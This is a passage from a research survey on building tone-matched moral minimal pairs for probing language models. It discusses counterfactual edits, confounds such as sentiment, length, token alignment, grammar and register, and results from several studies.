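A model trained on such texts has no way to tell the two kinds apart, so it uses both. An editor now adds an edit vector *z* to the text and reverses the label. The ideal edit moves the robust features to the average of the opposite class and leaves the spurious ones alone:

$$(x,\ y) \;\rightarrow\; (x + z,\ -y), \qquad z = (-2y\mu_r,\ 0)$$

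After this edit, every value of the spurious features occurs once with each label, so the features no longer correlate with the label, and a linear model fitted by least squares gives them no weight.

The same reasoning applies to any robust feature that the editor leaves alone. It too occurs equally often with both labels, so the model treats it as if it were spurious. Take three invented features of a moral text: whether the people affected consent, whether the act is fair, and whether the tone is cheerful. Each averages +1 in right acts and −1 in wrong ones, and varies around that average with a variance of 1. Least squares then gives these weights:

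| What the editors change | Weight on consent | Weight on fairness | Weight on cheerful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no edited texts) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Consent and fairness together | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Consent only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Editing only consent leaves the two texts in a pair with the same tone, as intended, but it also leaves them equally fair. A contest judge who awards the prize to her own sister has not overridden anyone's refusal, so the last model would probably classify her conduct as right, even though it is unfair.

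Joshi and He proved that incomplete edits can be worse than none. In one case of their model, the robust and spurious features are equally informative, and the edited features carry a quarter of the robust signal. If the spurious features then stop tracking the label, the average squared gap between the actual and ideal predictions is 0.30 with the edits and 0.17 without them.

A moral direction computed as a difference of means is affected even more directly, because for paired texts it is the average edit. If every pair resembles "He drove the car she had lent him" and "He drove the car she had refused him", the result is a consent direction, however many pairs are used and however well they match in tone. If half the pairs change consent and the other half change fairness, the average points equally towards both. Varying the edits is therefore as important as matching the texts.

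Experiments on inference pairs mostly support the analysis. Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' edits by type, such as inserting words, replacing words or adding a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. Trained on insertions, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, but 67.8% on replaced words and 55.0% on negations. Trained on 1,400 unedited examples, it scored 75.2% on replaced words and 69.3% on negations. Training on one broad type of edit, replacing whole phrases, generalized better and beat training on unedited data on some of the other types. Including more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples raised accuracy on a different inference dataset.

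The edits also strengthened an existing artifact in SNLI, where hypotheses with words such as "no" or "not" are mostly contradictions. On a test that adds an irrelevant phrase containing "not" to each hypothesis, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on unedited data. Moral pairs carry the same risk, because "without asking" or "did not" would predict the verdict if editors usually added these words to make an act wrong.

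### Do edited data still help?

Joshi and He found that the benefit of edited data shrinks as training sets grow and models improve. Edited inference data helped on a new dataset only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the edits, BERT rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text, fell from 73.8% to 70.0%.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find gains, mostly on edited texts. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) added human-written revisions to a classifier's training data. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 92.7% on ordinary film reviews and from 50.1% to 91.3% on edited ones. When the revisions changed the premises of inference pairs, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on ordinary pairs and 17 on edited pairs. The classifier started below the 87.4% that BERT had reached in 2019, and the revisions also gave it more training examples,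 so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

Other recent tests use revisions written by language models. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a rise from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited pairs, but only from 87.2% to 88.4% on the standard test. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), such revisions made classifiers less robust on English inference pairs but generally more robust on the SIB200 dataset. Some of this work still trains old models on little data. For example, a test in *Truth or Twist?* (2025) trains BERT on 500 examples and their edited versions.

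None of these results shows that a few hundred edited texts would improve a current large model, but researchers rarely write moral pairs for that purpose. They use the pairs to train a probe or compute a direction, usually with a linear method and few texts. Edits made the most difference when training sets were small and classifiers were simple, so the older results are still relevant to probing, although a probe works with the activations of a much stronger model.

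### Sexism and hate speech

Judging whether a post is sexist or hateful is closer to moral judgment than judging whether a review is positive. In *Call me sexist, but*, Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to make sexist tweets and survey statements non-sexist with as few changes as possible. One example in the instructions was "women are usually not as smart as men", which a worker could fix by deleting "not" or by changing "smart" to "tall". The researchers discarded the 2.3% of edited texts that raters still judged sexist.

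A linear classifier trained on existing tweets had an F1 of around 90% on similar tweets, but below 70% when edited tweets replaced the non-sexist ones, because the original data had made the task too easy. On the same tweets with their earlier labels, simply labeling every tweet with a gendered word as sexist reached 73%. A widely used toxicity score did worse than this on all the tweet datasets because it missed sexism in a neutral or positive tone. This is encouraging for moral pairs, since it shows that people do write objectionable things in a pleasant tone.

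The workers edited tweets only from sexist to non-sexist, so any trace of editing would indicate a non-sexist tweet. Samory and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting edited tweets to half of the non-sexist training examples.

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT models trained on equal amounts of data, with and without human-written edits. The table gives F1 averaged over the two classes.

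| Label | Same source, no edits | Same source, with edits | New source, no edits | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The edits lowered scores on familiar data and raised them on new data, most of all for sexism. Sen and colleagues also used word lists to classify the edits. For sexism, 79% of the edits involved gendered words, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". For hate speech, 55% involved positive or negative words. So people often change an evaluative label by changing the tone, unless the instructions forbid it. A moral dataset written under similar instructions would probably have the same flaw.

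The concentration on gendered words led to more false positives, as Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) found in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* when they tested BERT on tweets that contain such words. BERT wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless tweets as sexist when trained without edits and 37% when trained with them. Training with edits also made it miss fewer sexist tweets (33% instead of 64%), so part of the change may be that it flagged more tweets of any kind. Still, this is the closest evidence that a consent direction would make similar errors in practice. A probe trained only on consent pairs might label a harmless sentence immoral because someone in it refuses something.

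Hate speech is an exception. On the HateCheck test suite, training on edited data lowered BERT's false alarm rate from 24% to 8%. The model trained without edits had flagged friendly statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that the edited data helped because so many edits changed emotional words. A classifier evidently learns to rely on whatever the editors change. On HateCheck, mixing edits to identity terms with other kinds of edits reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score.

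Human editors also seem to have been worth paying for, at least in 2023. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) found that human-written edits were the most effective for these two labels, with ChatGPT's a close second.

### Editors who guess the context

A short text rarely contains everything its label depends on, so an editor has to fill in the rest. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, use the term "context-guessing machine" for any human or automatic editor that assumes the most likely context and edits accordingly.

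Mouli and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the product. Editors rewrite each review as if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion. Nine in ten reviewers are sincere and the rest are sarcastic. An editor who reads a positive review assumes that the reviewer likes the product, and writes a negative version. But a sarcastic reviewer who dislikes the product also writes positively, and would have written neutrally about a product they liked. No editor writes that neutral version, so the training data doesn't stop the classifier from treating neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, guessing the context (here, whether the reviewer is sincere or sarcastic) gives a weaker guarantee than covering every context.

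Their edits keep the label, whereas moral edits reverse it, so the theorem does not apply directly, but a similar difficulty arises. Most readers of "He emptied his mother's bank account" will assume theft. An editor might make the act innocent by changing "his mother's" to "his own", and the dataset would then link wrongdoing to other people's accounts. It would lack the innocent version in which his mother had asked him to close the account.

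Mouli and colleagues recommend giving annotators a range of likely contexts instead of letting them guess. For moral pairs, the context should also go into the text, because a language model can't infer it reliably from a bare sentence. In one pair, the mother could have asked him to empty the account or forbidden it. In another, the money could be for her rent or for his. The sentence about the account would stay the same in all four texts, and the verdict would depend on consent in the first pair and on purpose in the second.

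## How can the moral verdict flip while the emotional tone stays the same?

A writer can flip the moral verdict without changing the tone by keeping the act the same and changing a fact that decides whether it is right. Changing the verb is the easiest way to make a sentence immoral, but verbs such as "betrayed", "mocked" and "stole" also change the tone. The table gives an invented pair for each of six facts that can flip the verdict, with the moral version first.

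| Fact changed | Pair | Confound it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Ben ate the yoghurt marked "Ben" / "Tom". | A second person appears only in the wrong version. |
| Consent | Lea posted the photo after her friend said yes / no. | Words of refusal mark the wrong version. |
| Entitlement | The landlord kept the deposit of the tenant who had broken / replaced the window. | The tenant's conduct changes too, and the harsher word is in the right version. |
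| Motive | Ivan visited his aunt every Sunday for her company / money. | One motive is affectionate, and the other brings in the topic of money. |
| Person affected | The coach gave the last place on the team to the fastest / richest runner. | A social group, here the rich, becomes a sign of wrongdoing. |
| Promise | Rosa had promised her sister to sell / keep the piano, and she sold it. | The two halves of the sentence agree in the right version and conflict in the wrong one. |

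These confounds matter little in a single pair, but they become shortcuts when many pairs share them. Writers can counter this by adding pairs in which the same cue goes with the opposite verdict. For example, if Lea asks whether her friend would mind her posting the photo, "no" gives consent and "yes" refuses it. If a council sends its largest tax bill to the richest household, "richest" appears in the fair version and "poorest" in the unfair one.

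The entitlement pair also keeps the outcome the same. The tenant loses the deposit in both versions but deserves to lose it in only one. Readers may still feel sorrier for the tenant who replaced the window. Matching outcomes is harder with ownership pairs, because taking someone else's property causes a loss and using one's own does not.

Liga and colleagues use four sentence templates, which place the edit on the opening verb, a function word, an object or its modifier, or a closing phrase that explains why the person acts. Editing the opening verb is the most likely to change the tone, as in their pair about comforting or mocking a crying child. That pair passed their validation, in which five annotators judged which version was better and by what standard, but did not rate how pleasant either version sounded.

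Motives are difficult to change without changing the tone, because the words for them are often loaded. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) leaves a scenario about a Dr Bauer unchanged and adds a sentence saying that he acted "because he wanted to harm Dr Schmitt" or "because he wanted to protect the patients". "Harm" and "protect" differ in sentiment, and the two motives concern different people. Two further versions help to separate these effects. One says that Bauer acted "although he did not want to harm Dr Schmitt", which keeps the word "harm" but removes the motive, and the other says only that he acted on a Tuesday afternoon. If a probe gives the same score whether the sentence says that Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt or that he did not, it is responding to the word "harm" rather than the motive.

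### One pair in three drafts

A first draft of a pair about a lost umbrella might be "Ana kindly returned the umbrella" and "Ana stole the umbrella". "Kindly" is approving and "stole" is condemning, so a classifier can label both sentences without any information about who owns the umbrella. The sentences also describe different acts, and the first is one word longer.

The second draft is "Ana returned the umbrella a stranger had left at the café" and "Ana kept the umbrella a stranger had left at the café". Both sentences now have eleven words, and neither openly compliments or accuses Ana. But the verdict still depends on the verb. "Returned" suggests a good deed in many contexts, so if it occurs in many pairs, word frequencies will predict the label. The outcomes also differ, since the stranger gets the umbrella back in only one version.

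The third draft moves the edit to the owner: "Smiling, Ana took home the umbrella she had left at the café" and "Smiling, Ana took home the umbrella a stranger had left at the café". Ana now does the same thing with the same expression in both sentences. Several differences remain:

- The wrong version is one word longer and mentions a second person.
- The stranger loses an umbrella, and nobody loses anything in the other version.
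- Taking home one's own umbrella is permissible but not admirable, so the pair contrasts wrong with neutral, not wrong with right.
- Some readers will assume that Ana means to find the owner.
- Ana's smile suggests relief in one version and satisfaction with a theft in the other.

Replacing "she" with "her flatmate" and "a stranger" with "another guest" solves some of these problems. Both versions then have the same number of words and mention someone besides Ana, and in the morally right version she does her flatmate a small favour. The guest's loss, the doubt about Ana's plans and the smile remain, though the smile is better left out.

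### What an added emotion does to the verdict

Adding the same emotional word to both texts in a pair can change how good or bad the conduct looks, even though it seems to match their tone. In *I'll Know What You're Like When I See How You Feel*, Ames and Johar (2009) showed 91 people short scenes in words and photographs. In one scene, a manager tips coffee over her assistant's desk and trousers, then smiles, grimaces or shows no emotion. In another, a man shows one of the same three expressions after agreeing to help a colleague.

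When the character smiled instead of grimacing, people's impression of helpers improved by 0.89 standard deviations and their impression of harm-doers worsened by 0.51, though the second effect falls just short of the usual two-sided 5% threshold for significance. People apparently inferred the character's intentions from the expression and judged the character accordingly. The effect also depends on how much else they know about the character. In a second experiment, a smiling helper made a better impression than an expressionless one after one helpful act (5.37 against 4.73 on a seven-point scale), but not after five (6.06 against 6.12). Most minimal pairs describe a single act, so the expression is likely to matter in them.

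Giving the actor a flat expression can also affect the moral verdict. *The Cognition of Severe Moral Failure* cites an experiment by Gromet and colleagues in which people tended to regard someone as immoral for being indifferent to the suffering they inflicted, as well as for enjoying it. Saying that a cruel act was done "calmly" may therefore make it look worse.

Language models also respond to added emotion, as Saim and Jiang found with their joyful and remorseful narrators. They took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1 added one of six positive emotions to one copy of each situation and one of six negative emotions to another, without giving a reason for the feeling. The table shows the average change in each model's seven-point acceptability rating, with and without the two emotions that most often went against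 the general pattern.

| Model | Positive emotions | Positive, without relief | Negative emotions | Negative, without remorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | +1.24 | −1.15 | −1.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | +1.24 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.90 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +1.01 | +0.15 | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | +0.60 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | +0.23 | −0.24 | −0.47 |
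| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.17 | −0.37 |

When remorse was excluded, negative emotions lowered the average acceptability rating in every model. Remorse often raised the rating. For situations covered by widely shared norms, it added 1.79 points in Qwen-3-30B and 0.76 in Llama-3.3-70B. Relief often lowered acceptability, perhaps because a relieved narrator seems to have had something to worry about. Four human annotators rated 100 of the situations, with average scores of 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with positive emotions and 4.07 with negative ones. Remorse raised all four annotators' ratings, so the models' response to it may reflect ordinary human judgment.

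The experiment may overstate the size of these effects, because the prompt told the models to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability of the conduct. It also lacks a control version with an unemotional phrase added, which would show how much any addition changes the ratings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different test on similar posts, in which adding a trivial detail, such as that a conversation took place over breakfast, changed 6.9% of models' verdicts. A closing line meant to push the verdict towards blame, such as "I feel like I messed up here", changed 10.5%. Some of the changes that follow an added emotion are therefore probably unrelated to emotion.

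The most important question for matched pairs is whether an emotion affects both members equally, and Saim and Jiang's results on the ETHICS claims about what people deserve suggest that it does not. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding the same word for remorse to both kinds of claim raised the ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.70 points and of reasonable ones by only 0.53, which narrowed the gap between them by 1.17 points. Anger and other negative emotions also generally narrowed the gap, by lowering the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones, although unreasonable claims may have had less room to fall.

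A simple model shows what this does to a moral direction. Let *y* be +1 for a right act and −1 for a wrong one, and let *s* be +1 if the text has a cheerful word and −1 if it has a grim one. The average activation is then

$$h(y, s) = \mu + y\,a + s\,b + y\,s\,c$$

where *μ* is what all the texts have in common, *a* is the effect of the verdict, *b* is the effect of tone, and *c* is the extra effect of a particular combination of verdict and tone, such as smiling at someone else's misfortune. If both members of every pair have a cheerful word, *b* cancels and the difference is 2(*a* + *c*). With a grim word in every pair, it is 2(*a* − *c*). A direction computed only from smiling characters therefore mixes the moral verdict with the contrast between generosity and gloating. With half the pairs cheerful and half grim, the average is 2*a*, provided the strength of the combined effect is the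 same in both halves.

A writer can keep *c* small by attaching the tone to something unrelated to the character's motives, such as the music in the café. Even the weather can affect the moral verdict. Taking a stranger's umbrella is worse on a rainy evening, because the stranger gets wet.

### Grim rightful acts and cheerful wrongs

The invented sentences in this table vary the tone across the set but keep it the same within each pair.

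| Tone | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Everyone danced at the birthday party Paul had paid for with his own savings. | Everyone danced at the birthday party Paul had paid for with his client's savings. |
| Grim | The vet gave the dying dog a lethal injection, which its owner had requested. | The vet gave the dying dog a lethal injection, which its owner had refused. |

The guests are the ones enjoying themselves, and they presumably don't know where the money came from, so their pleasure reveals little about Paul. The text can describe a wrong and still be pleasant to read because it doesn't show the client's loss. Both texts in the vet's pair describe the same death, and the moral verdict depends on consent. "Requested" and "refused" are both formal and fairly neutral, although "refused" implies a conflict.

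The most informative items are cheerful texts about wrong acts and grim texts about right ones, because a probe that detects only tone would misclassify both. A researcher should therefore report accuracy on these two kinds of text separately. An average over the whole set could hide the failures of a probe that uses both tone and morality and errs mainly when they conflict.

The episodes that Shirai and Watanabe collected contain hardly any pleasant wrongs, so a writer has to look for them. Misused money, broken confidences and undeserved prizes are promising subjects because the people in the scene can enjoy themselves while someone elsewhere is harmed. Acts that are right but grim are easier to find, in medicine, policing and the care of the dying. But if all the grim texts are set in hospitals and all the cheerful ones at parties, tone becomes tied to topic, which matters if the researcher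 later wants to study tone too.

### Two hundred compositional pairs

In June 2026, Reblitz-Richardson published 200 handwritten pairs, 50 in each of four constructions. The two sentences in a pair share a main verb and differ in one or two milder words. The pairs are "compositional" in that each sentence's moral status is supposed to depend on how those words combine with the act.

| Construction | Example (moral / immoral) | Lexical floor |
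|---|---|---|
| Motive | He invited the new colleague to lunch to make her feel welcome / unwelcome | 0.64 |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the hungry / wealthy stranger | 0.59 |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister safe / hurt | 0.61 |
| Role reversal | The judge accepted the gift to free the innocent / guilty prisoner | 0.57 |

Every pair had to pass five automatic checks, or gates:

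- The two sentences differ in length by no more than two words.
- Each sentence has between 8 and 20 words.
- The two sentences share at least 60% of their content words, which excludes words such as "the" and "to".
- Neither sentence contains any of 47 strongly charged words, such as "murder", "torture" and "stole".
- No sentence occurs twice in the dataset.

The word-overlap gate limits how many words an edit can change, and meeting it took about five rounds of rewriting.

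The lexical floor is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from word counts alone. Reblitz-Richardson counted the words in each sentence, gave less weight to words that occur in many sentences, and trained a logistic regression on the result. In each of five rounds, the classifier trained on four-fifths of the pairs and labelled the rest, so it labelled every pair once. Both members of a pair stayed on the same side of the split, because training on one would push the classifier towards the wrong answer on the other, which is almost identical but has the opposite label. The score is the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher, so a classifier that is right 37% of the time scores 0.63.

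The floor was 0.63 for all 200 pairs and 0.86 for a separate set of 240 pairs that swap a single morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" for "greeted". The milder edits in the 200 pairs evidently leave much smaller differences in word counts. But the two sets also differ in what they contrast, since the single-word pairs compare wrong acts with neutral ones.

A probe can exceed the lexical floor and still rely on words it saw in training, so Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on three of the constructions and tested them on the fourth, whose changed words hardly overlap with those in training. A probe that has only learned to label "hungry" as moral and "guilty" as immoral will do badly on pairs about motives.

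In the final version of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the probe averaged 0.85 on the held-out construction, with four scores ranging from 0.80 to 0.91. Word counts averaged 0.60 in the same test. On new pairs from familiar constructions, the probe scored only slightly higher, at 0.86. Within each construction, it exceeded the lexical floor by 0.20 to 0.28. Before training, the transfer score was only 0.55, so the probe was using something the model had learned. The score reached 0.78 after 5,000 training steps and about 0.82 after 9,000.

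### Do the compositional pairs control tone?

These results rule out a probe that recognises only particular words, but not one that recognises sentiment. A word-count classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, so training on one doesn't help it classify the other. A language model can represent both as unpleasant, so a probe that detects unpleasantness could transfer from motives to consequences. The gap between 0.85 and 0.60 could therefore come from a representation of either morality or sentiment.

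A low lexical floor isn't evidence of matched tone either. Word counts can be used to label new pairs only if the changed words recur across pairs. Suppose a set has 200 pairs, each with a compliment and an insult that appear in no other pair. The floor would be close to 0.5, even though every label could be predicted from tone.

None of the five gates measures sentiment. The blocklist removes the harshest words, but it allows "protect" and "humiliate", "safe" and "hurt", and "innocent" and "guilty". In six of Reblitz-Richardson's eight example pairs, the changed words are more pleasant in the moral version. "Guilty" is also a moral term, although it describes the prisoner and not the judge whose conduct is at issue.

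The two exceptions are both target pairs. The moral versions have a "hungry" stranger and a "shivering" child, while the immoral ones have a "wealthy" stranger and a "bored" heir. If the other target pairs are similar, a probe that used only word sentiment would tend to get this construction backwards after training on the other three. The lowest transfer score for any construction was 0.80, which suggests that the probe uses more than word sentiment. This argument fails if the transfer scores follow the same rule as the lexical floor, because a consistently wrong probe would then score well too.

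Even if the argument holds, the pleasantness of the event remains a possible explanation. Feeding a hungry person is a happier event than feeding a wealthy one, and being made welcome is happier than being made unwelcome, so a probe for good outcomes could transfer across all four constructions. The target pairs also seem to separate more admirable acts from less admirable ones, rather than right from wrong, since giving bread to a wealthy stranger may be a waste but is hardly wrong.

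Despite its name, the role-reversal construction changes words in both of its printed examples instead of exchanging two people's roles. A stricter pair can reverse the roles using exactly the same words: "She lied about the vase so that she, and not her brother, got the blame" and "She lied about the vase so that her brother, and not she, got the blame". The sister shields her brother in the first sentence and frames him in the second, but only the word order differs. Any classifier based on word counts must therefore give both sentences the same label and get exactly one of them right. The individual words also have the same sentiment, and somebody gets the blame in both versions.

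## How are length, grammar, register and framing held fixed?

Two texts can match in tone and still differ in form. The immoral version may be longer, clumsier or more casual than the moral one, or have a different narrator. If such a difference recurs across pairs, it becomes part of the moral direction, just as a difference in tone would.

### Length and token alignment

*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attention outputs in the second layer correlate strongly with the number of tokens a model has generated so far. Scaling the units involved changed the length of the output without making it less informative. These results concern text that models write, but models probably also represent the length of text they read. If descriptions of wrong acts usually need an extra phrase to introduce a victim, a probe could use length as a sign of wrongdoing.

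For a probe or a difference of means, small differences in length do little harm as long as neither side is consistently longer. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) allows one sentence in a pair to be up to 1.5 times as long as the other, such as twelve words against eight. This limit would still allow the immoral sentence to be longer in every pair, so researchers should also check that the average signed difference in length is close to zero.

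Activation patching needs exactly equal token counts, because it copies activations from one text to the other position by position. Suppose a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) has a single token for "bought" but splits "borrowed" into two. The bicycle sentences then line up like this from the seventh token on:

| Position | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bought" version | bought | from | a | neighbour | (none) |
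| "Borrowed" version | borrow | ed | from | a | neighbour |

Copying activations from the first version to the second replaces the activation for "ed" with the one for "from", and no activation is copied to the final position, where the researcher reads the model's answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that the activation at a position usually contains information about the token there and its neighbours, so a replacement from a different token is likely to bring in inconsistent information. The answer may then change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

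Liga and colleagues found such an error in their own earlier analysis. Of their 73 original moral pairs, 26 or 27 had unequal token counts, depending on the tokenizer. The pairs had seemed to fall into two types. In "flat" pairs (77 to 84%), patching gave the same result whichever layer it started from, while in "layered" pairs the result varied. But in all 665 combinations of model and pair, the layered pattern appeared exactly when the worse version had more tokens. The split therefore came from the token misalignment and gave no information about how the models process moral text.

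Equal word counts do not guarantee equal token counts, and a pair that matches in one tokenizer may not match in another. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) ran English, Hebrew and Russian slang words through Gemma 2's tokenizer. The English words took about one token each, while the Hebrew and Russian words took nearly two. Models in the same family often share a tokenizer, so Liga and colleagues had to check only three for their 14 models, and they rewrote their pairs to have equal token counts in all three.

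Two versions with the same number of tokens can still be misaligned in the middle, if one word is a token longer and a later word a token shorter. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) describes a stricter rule for pairs of sentences about grammatical number, in which every word boundary must fall at the same token position and all tokens after the subject must be identical. The second requirement is also useful for moral pairs when a researcher reads activations at the last token. If the edit is the last word, as in "after her friend said yes / no", the activation there will largely reflect the word itself. Adding the same few words to the end of both versions avoids this. Adding a filler token to the shorter version equalises the token count, but the filler becomes a new cue because it occurs in only one version.

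### Grammar

Hurried editing leaves mistakes, which can accumulate on one side of a dataset. The best evidence that models mix grammar with morality comes from Cho and colleagues, who varied the two independently in test sentences. They wrote 17 actions (seven good, three neutral and seven bad) in four versions each, with no errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more. For example, "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" becomes "I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patient" in the version with two or three errors.

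One group of 67 English speakers rated how moral the acts were, and another group of 67 rated the grammar. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.05. Many models separated morality from grammar less well. The correlation between a model's own two sets of ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B.

Grammatical errors barely affected the models' moral ratings, but bad acts lowered their grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water, despite the grammatical error.

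The result was similar for prices. Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to each of the 17 sentences, at four price levels, and had models rate the object's value. In one sentence, the narrator notices a nurse's watch while donating a kidney, and the watch ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe. The table's first two columns of numbers compare each model's grammar ratings with people's ratings of grammar and of morality. The last two compare its price ratings with actual prices (on a logarithmic scale) and with moral ratings.

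| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Price ratings and actual prices | Price ratings and moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
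| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The last three models show almost no mixing of either kind, and Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4 nano show it only for prices. Cho and colleagues describe the grammar effect as largely confined to open models, but Kimi K2.5 and the two GPT-OSS models are open and hardly show it. GPT-3.5 is an old closed model, yet its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with human moral ratings. The number of parameters did not predict the effect. Nobody asked people to estimate the prices for comparison, and they might also undervalue a clock displayed next to counterfeit medicine.

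Bad acts and bad grammar are both unusual in ordinary text, so models might be giving low ratings to any unusual sentence. To test this, Cho and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which a model assigns a lower probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.59 with grammar ratings but only −0.15 with moral ratings. Moral and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 in a set of sentences with the same perplexity at every level of error, so rarity explains little of the link between the two ratings.

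The mixing also appears inside the models. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along a moral direction and a grammar direction had a correlation of 0.75. To test whether the moral direction influences the other ratings, Cho and colleagues changed each activation *x* as follows, where *d* is the moral direction scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - 2\,(d \cdot x)\,d$$

Subtracting the moral component once, which would delete it, gave unreliable results. Subtracting it twice reverses it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. It also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's when applied in the middle layers, and raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did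 not change consistently.

The moral direction therefore contains something that interferes with judgments of grammar and price. Cho and colleagues computed the direction from sentences they had not matched in tone, so unpleasantness alone, rather than morality, could be lowering the ratings. Repeating the experiment with a direction computed from tone-matched pairs would help separate the two explanations.

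A few random mistakes in a moral dataset are probably harmless, since errors did not significantly shift a sentence's position along the moral direction in layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B. Mistakes that occur mainly in the immoral versions may not be, so both versions should have the same tense, voice and clause structure. Automatic checks can help find mistakes. For instance, *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) scored sentences with a classifier trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not.

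### Register

Matching register starts with word choice. "Took", "nicked" and "misappropriated" can describe the same theft, but they differ in formality, strength of condemnation and frequency. A convenient measure of frequency is the base-10 logarithm of a word's count per billion words, so a difference of 1 means one word is ten times as common as the other. Matching frequency also helps match length, because tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces.

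Avoiding slang words does not remove register from the activations. Kialy and colleagues collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word has a literal or a slang meaning, such as "a big fire in London" and "that movie was straight fire". They analysed Gemma 2 9B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each language, they listed the 100 features most strongly associated with slang. Nine features in one layer and ten in another appeared on all three lists, compared with an average of 0.74 when they shuffled the labels.

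Adding these shared features to the model's activations changed the formality of its output, even in six languages not used to select them. The model evidently represents informality as something more general than a list of words. Some of the features may also respond to sentiment, since slang uses of "fire" and "sick" usually express praise.

A technical register can even be easier to find in activations than the property it is supposed to signal. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models group chats in which one person defends an estimate that conflicts with the others'. Some versions support the estimate with a suitable method and valid statistics, some with inappropriate jargon, and some with a suitable method and impossible statistics. The researchers trained probes on one subject area and tested them on another. Probes for the kind of methodological language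 scored 0.83 and 0.92 in two models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes for whether the statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56. If the wrong acts in a moral dataset sound clinical and the right ones don't, a probe may learn the clinical language instead of the moral difference.

The simplest way to measure register is to count its markers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formality partly by the share of words with Latin roots, passive verbs, hedges such as "perhaps", and linking words such as "therefore". These counts are easy to interpret, but single sentences are often too short to contain any markers, so it is better to compare totals for all the moral texts and all the immoral ones.

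Style embeddings are an alternative. They turn texts into vectors and are meant to put texts in the same style close together, whatever the topic. Patel and colleagues trained one on near-exact paraphrases written by GPT-4, with 100 pairs of sentences for each of 40 features, including formal tone, active voice and contractions. In each pair, one sentence has the feature and the other has the same content with less of the feature or none. Human annotators agreed with 92% of the labels.

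Training uses three sentences at a time: an anchor *a*, a sentence *p* with the same style but different content, and a sentence *n* with a different style. In half of the cases, *n* is a paraphrase of the anchor. Training the embedding *f* minimises the sum of

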